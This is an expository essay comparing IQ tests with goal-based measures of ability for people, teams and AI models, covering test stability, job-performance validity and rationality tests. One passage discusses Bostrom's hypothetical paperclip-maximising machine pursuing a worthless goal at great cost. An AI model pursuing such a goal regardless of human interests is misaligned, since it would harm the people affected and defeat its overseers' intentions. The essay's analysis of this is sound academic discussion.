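GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it couldn't keep what it learned from one conversation to the next. These scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, so they don't show how GPT-6 Astra or others of its generation would score.

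This method avoids the worst problem with machine IQ because it does not score a model against an average machine, so the model's score stays the same however many other models appear. It also produces a profile that shows where the model falls short.

The total is harder to interpret. A model with full marks in nine areas and none in long-term storage would score 90%, but it would be like an employee who forgets every morning what happened the day before. A geometric mean of the areas would instead give both that model and GPT-5 a score of zero. The equal weights also aren't based on any stated purpose. A company could use a model without hearing or long-term storage to translate documents, but not as a colleague for the next five years.

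As with the harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, the score also depends on what counts as the solver. Software that saves notes and retrieves them later gives a language model something like long-term storage, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard such aids as workarounds for a missing ability.

The ten areas are based on how abilities vary among people. These abilities correlate in people, so a person with full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories would have a medical disorder. GPT-5 had that combination of scores, so the list may divide a machine's abilities in the wrong places or leave out abilities that no person has. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so a program that multiplies a million times faster than anyone scores no higher for its speed.

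### What a factor says about one solver

Hendrycks and colleagues' score at least describes what one model can do. A factor such as g or c describes how solvers in a population differ, so it can stay the same while their abilities change. Suppose a course raised the scores of all 40 groups in Woolley and colleagues' first experiment by ten points on every task. Every group could then do more, but the correlations between tasks would not change, and the first factor would still explain 43% of the variance. Each group's recalculated c would also be the same, because it measures the group's distance from an average that has risen too.

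A population can have great ability without having a general factor. A thousand identical copies of an excellent program would all get the same results, so there would be no differences for a factor to explain. A strong factor also does not imply much ability. Researchers have found a general factor in the test results of pigeons, but this does not mean that pigeons are as able as people.

A common factor also cannot show whether a particular solver is general. Some people in the maze study were very general, although the group's results showed little evidence of a common factor.

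A factor can help predict which members of a population will do better than others on a new task. In the checkers experiment, c accounted for about 27% of the differences between groups, which is useful to someone who has to pick one of 40 similar teams and has no time to try them all. To find out whether the chosen team can do a particular job, such as repairing a waterworks, that person would have to test it on that job.

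## What is gained and what is lost compared with IQ

A waterworks hiring an engineer can give applicants an IQ test or score how well each of them repairs a broken pump. If it chooses the pump test, the main thing it gives up is the more than a century of research behind IQ tests.

### How stable IQ scores are

Employers and schools usually want a score that will still hold in a few years. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 205 studies of 87,408 people who took cognitive tests more than once. For 20-year-olds who repeated a test after five years, the average correlation between the two results was 0.76. With that correlation, someone with an IQ of 130 at age 20 can expect to score about 123 at age 25 (100 + 0.76 × 30), with a 95% range from roughly 104 to 142.

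General intelligence was the most stable of the abilities. Breit and colleagues treat a correlation of 0.80 as the minimum for diagnosing an individual. The average for 20-year-olds falls just short of this, though the researchers report that adults generally meet it for more than five years. Children meet it only if they are older than 7 and the interval is short. People's rank order in IQ partly persists into old age. In the Scottish Mental Surveys, IQ at age 11 correlated at 0.67 with IQ 59 years later and at 0.54 with IQ 79 years later.

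Nobody has built up a comparable record for optimization power, K or time horizons. It would also cost more to do so, because practical tasks take longer than IQ subtests and their results probably agree less with each other. A standard formula gives the reliability of a total score from the number of tasks, n, and their average correlation, r:

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Seven subtests that correlate at 0.4 take about 45 minutes and together have a reliability of 0.82. The group tasks in Woolley and colleagues' first experiment correlated at 0.28, so an evaluator would need 11 of them to reach a reliability of 0.80. If repair jobs correlated at only 0.1, because luck and specialised knowledge affected each one, the evaluator would need 36 jobs. At half a day per job, each applicant would spend 18 days on the test.

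### What IQ predicts at school and at work

*Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* cites a correlation of 0.42 between g and academic success. It also cites a large study of American students by Mattern and Patterson, in which first-year college grades correlated at 0.367 with scores on the SAT, a college admission test, at 0.370 with high school grades, and at 0.468 with the two combined. Each predictor alone therefore accounted for about 14% of the variation in college grades, and the two together for 22%. A student's record of attaining goals at school predicted college grades about as well as the test did, and each contained information that the other lacked.

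These figures cover only students whom colleges had admitted, which probably makes them too low. Employers' data have the same problem, known as range restriction. If a firm hires only people with IQs above 120, its staff differ too little in IQ for it to explain much of the difference in their work, even if it would have explained a lot among all the applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. They adjust it again because supervisors' ratings are an unreliable measure of performance.

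After such adjustments, Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51 in 1998, and this became the standard figure. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) that such figures were considerably too high, and lowered this one to 0.31. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), their follow-up article, explains why. About 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and their employers had almost never used that test to hire them. If a firm chose its staff by interviews that had little to do with IQ, the staff would vary in IQ almost as much as the applicants had, and there would be little to correct. Earlier reviewers had nevertheless applied large corrections, taken from studies in which applicants took the test before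 the firm chose among them.

*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) puts the correlation even lower, at 0.22, for studies from this century. The last column below shows what each estimate means for an employer who hires people with above-average scores, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve. Hiring at random would give 50%.

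| Estimate | Correlation | Share of performance differences explained | High scorers who perform above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
| Studies from this century | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that Sackett and colleagues assumed there was little range restriction instead of checking. Most of the older data come from the US Employment Service, whose manual reports how widely scores varied in each sample, and the scores varied less than in the working population as a whole. Ones and Viswesvaran say the cause of the narrower range doesn't matter, since dismissals, promotions and people's drift towards jobs that suit them can narrow it as much as hiring does. They recommend the estimates that Hunter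 and two co-authors published from these data in 2006, which run from 0.39 for unskilled jobs to 0.74 for professional and managerial ones.

Much of this disagreement is about how far to adjust the same raw correlation, which is 0.26 for technicians and skilled workers in those data. Correcting only for unreliable ratings, with the reliability of 0.60 that Sackett and colleagues used, raises it to 0.26/√0.60, or 0.34. In the table that Ones and Viswesvaran reproduce, the corrected correlation is 0.49 if employers selected directly on the test and 0.66 if they selected on something related to it.

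Both sides may be partly right, but about different decades. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, analysed 649 correlations from four periods. They found that applicants for any one occupation have become more alike, which they attribute to the spread of education, so it is no longer right to compare employees with the whole working population. Corrections for range restriction are now minimal in about 75% of cases. The share of performance differences that ability explains falls by up to 16-fold, from 42.3% in the old corrected figures to 2.6% in recent ones.

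The argument has continued since then. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) call the 2022 ranking of hiring methods "flawed and misleading", because differences between methods may reflect differences in range restriction. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, answer that most of these objections don't concern their rule against correcting without good information. In September 2025, Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues published a further defence of ability tests. An employer today would do best to expect a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between test scores and overall performance, though it may be higher in complex jobs.

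Personnel psychologists call a task like the broken pump a work sample. In the 2022 estimates, work samples had a correlation of 0.33 with job performance, barely above the 0.31 for ability tests, but the results for work samples varied less from study to study. Tests of job knowledge reached 0.40, and structured interviews, which put the same job-related questions to everyone, reached 0.42. Combining six methods, including an ability test, gave a correlation of 0.61, which fell to 0.56 without the ability test.

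A work sample is useful only if the applicants already know the work. If the waterworks plans expensive training for beginners, an ability test remains the best available predictor, according to Sackett and colleagues, although nobody has rechecked the older training figures for excessive corrections. American employers also have to consider the gap between the average scores of white and Black people. Ability tests have the largest gap of any method on the list, at 0.79 standard deviations. The gap is still 0.67 for work samples, but 0.23 for structured interviews.

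### What success leaves unexplained

Suppose two trainees each repair 45% of the pumps they attempt. One finds the fault 90% of the time but gives up on half of those repairs. The other finds the fault only half the time but then completes 90% of those repairs. The first needs encouragement and the second needs training in fault-finding, but you can't tell that from their scores. A worn-out wrench or a run of difficult pumps could also have produced 45%.

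School grades reflect a similar mixture. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* cites research in which high school grades correlated at 0.32 to 0.40 with g, and at 0.32 with conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful and hard-working. Among 3,775 German students in their final years of school, the two traits contributed independently to grades, with no sign that conscientiousness helped more intelligent students more. A teacher therefore can't tell from good grades alone whether a student learns quickly or works hard.

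An IQ test battery gives a psychologist more information than a measure of goal attainment does. A woman who does well on vocabulary but badly at repeating and reordering digits may have trouble holding information in mind, which would explain why she loses track of spoken instructions. But this explanation comes from her subtest scores, and her total IQ score adds little to it.

Breit and colleagues mention tentative evidence that a person's pattern of subtest scores is moderately stable over time in high-ability groups but has little stability in low-ability groups, which include many of the people who most need a diagnosis.

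An evaluator can partly explain a result by testing the parts of a task separately, as Everitt and colleagues did with language models and blocks. The trainees could diagnose ten faults without repairing them and then repair ten pumps with the faults already marked. This takes longer, though, and the more finely the evaluator divides the task, the more the parts resemble the subtests of an IQ battery.

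### What the waterworks gains

The pump test also works for a team or a repair program, neither of which could get a meaningful IQ. A score of zero on the test means doing no better than chance. IQ only shows distance from an average, so an IQ of 140 doesn't represent twice as much ability as an IQ of 70. Suppose random repairs fix 10% of the pumps, an engineer fixes 55% and a program fixes 32.5%. After correcting for chance, the engineer scores (0.55 − 0.10)/0.90, or 0.50, and the program scores 0.25, so the engineer's improvement over chance on these pumps is twice the program's.

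These scores don't need a norm group either, so they stay the same whoever else takes the test. Comparison groups can cause trouble, and much of the dispute over job performance is about whether to compare employees with the whole working population or with other applicants. But without norms, parents who learn that their seven-year-old solved 12 out of 20 puzzles don't know whether this is unusual for her age. An evaluator can collect norms for a goal-based test and report them next to the score, without making the score depend on them.

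A goal-based measure should also give credit for planning, persistence and cooperation, but only if the tasks require them. Sackett and colleagues describe a large US Army research project of the 1980s, in which trained observers watched soldiers do tasks such as fixing a broken radio and ticked off each correct step. Most people will try hard for a short time while somebody is watching, so such a test measures the best they can do, whereas their everyday work also depends on how hard they usually try. A one-hour pump test is therefore little better than an IQ test at measuring persistence. The waterworks would learn much more from a repair that takes a week and goes wrong twice. To measure cooperation, it would have to test the team together, since the collective intelligence factor, c, is only weakly related to the members' own intelligence scores.

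### Tests of what IQ leaves out

If attaining goals takes more than IQ tests measure, a test of the missing abilities should improve predictions of how well people do. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak tried to measure one such ability, rationality, with their Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, published in 2016. They regard people as rational if their beliefs fit the evidence and their choices serve their goals, and they argue that clever people often fall short in both respects. Their test includes measures of reasoning about probability, overconfidence and willingness to wait for a larger reward.

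For example, suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people there will be about one real case and 50 false alarms, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. Many people think a positive result makes the disease almost certain, and even someone who can do the arithmetic may not notice that it is needed.

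Total scores on the rational-thinking test correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability, so the two share about half of their variance. The true overlap is probably greater because neither measure is perfectly reliable. If both had a reliability of 0.85, the underlying correlation would be 0.7/0.85, or 0.82. Some clever people could still reason badly, but far fewer than if rational thinking were a separate ability. The test also measures how people answer questions about decisions, and they may decide differently when their own money or health is at stake.

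In a 2017 study, Heather Butler, Christopher Pentoney and Mabelle Bong gave 244 people a critical-thinking test and an intelligence test, and asked which of a list of negative life events had happened to them. The events ranged from paying a late fee on a rented film to catching a sexually transmitted disease. People with higher scores on either test reported fewer events, but critical-thinking scores were the better predictor, and adding them to intelligence scores improved the prediction.

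This is some of the most direct support for looking beyond IQ, but it comes from one fairly small study that relied on self-reports. People's circumstances also affect the results, since someone with plenty of savings can pay every bill on time without much thought, and someone who never rents a film can't return one late. Avoiding trouble is also only part of attaining goals. A person who attempts nothing ambitious may have few failures to report.

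The psychologist Robert Sternberg comes closest to defining human intelligence as goal attainment. He defines "successful intelligence" as the ability to achieve one's own goals in life, within one's own society, by making the most of one's strengths and compensating for one's weaknesses. He divides it into analytical, creative and practical abilities, and argues that IQ tests mostly measure the first. In 2006 he and his collaborators reported that combining the SAT with tests of creative and practical skills, such as writing captions for cartoons, roughly doubled how much of the variation in first-year college grades they could explain.

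Critics doubt that Sternberg has found separate kinds of intelligence. In 2003, Linda Gottfredson argued that the published evidence did not show a practical intelligence that was distinct from g and as widely useful. The same year, Nathan Brody reanalysed results from one of Sternberg's tests and concluded that its three scores were related to each other and to g. The gain in predicting college grades is also less impressive when compared with the gain from high school grades, which colleges already have. In a different sample, Mattern and Patterson found that high school grades raised the explained share from about 13% to 22%.

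Situational judgement tests, which ask applicants how they would handle problems at work, measure something like Sternberg's practical intelligence. Their correlation with job performance in Sackett and colleagues' list is 0.26, slightly below that of ability tests. The evidence from people therefore supports measuring more than cognitive ability, but it offers no single replacement for IQ tests that predicts much better. Adding a measure of conscientiousness or a record of past results seems to improve prediction at least as much as redefining intelligence does.

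### Goals that are not worth attaining

A different objection, from Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) in *Unsocial Intelligence*, is that definitions like Legg and Hutter's treat intelligence purely as a means to whatever ends a solver has. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that tries to fill the world with as many paperclips as possible, which could score very highly on a goal-based measure although hardly anyone would think its goal worth pursuing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that intelligence could instead include the ability to work out which goals are worthwhile. A machine with that ability could question or refuse an assignment, and they think a definition that leaves it out encourages developers to build obedient optimisers.

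One reply is that a measure of ability doesn't have to measure worth. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. We can recognise a poisoner's skill in chemistry without approving of the poison, and we need to recognise it to know how dangerous he is. A measure that gave low scores to solvers with bad goals would hide the most dangerous ones. IQ tests don't judge people's goals either, so the objection gives no reason to prefer them.

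The reply is convincing about what a score means, but it doesn't settle which tasks an evaluator should choose. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that "intelligence" is a term of praise as well as a description, and that institutions tend to reorganise around what they measure. If a government funds the programs that complete the most assignments, developers have little reason to build one that objects to a harmful assignment.

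The term "goal-attainment ability" carries less praise than "IQ". An evaluator can test judgement separately, for example by ordering a scheduling program to plan delivery routes that leave the drivers no time to sleep, and giving it credit for pointing out the problem. But the evaluator has to decide in advance that the order is bad, so the score would measure agreement with the evaluator's values rather than an ability to discover the right ones.

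### Which measure suits which use

| Use | Better measure | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting a person | A work sample or structured interview for trained applicants; an ability test for beginners | Work samples predict about as well as ability tests but need existing skills. Ability tests are quick and predict how well people learn. |
| Diagnosing a difficulty | An IQ-style battery, using the subtests more than the total | A failure at a practical goal doesn't show which ability was missing. Age norms show whether a result is unusual. |
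| Comparing a team with a program | A goal-based measure | Both can attempt the same tasks within the same budget, and they have no natural norm group in common. |
| Tracking AI progress | A goal-based measure with fixed tasks, tools and budgets | Scores don't shift when new models appear, but evaluators must add harder tasks before the best models solve them all. |
| Comparing species | A goal-based measure on a task that both can attempt | A shared puzzle, such as moving a load through a maze, allows a comparison on that puzzle, though not a ranking of the species in general. |
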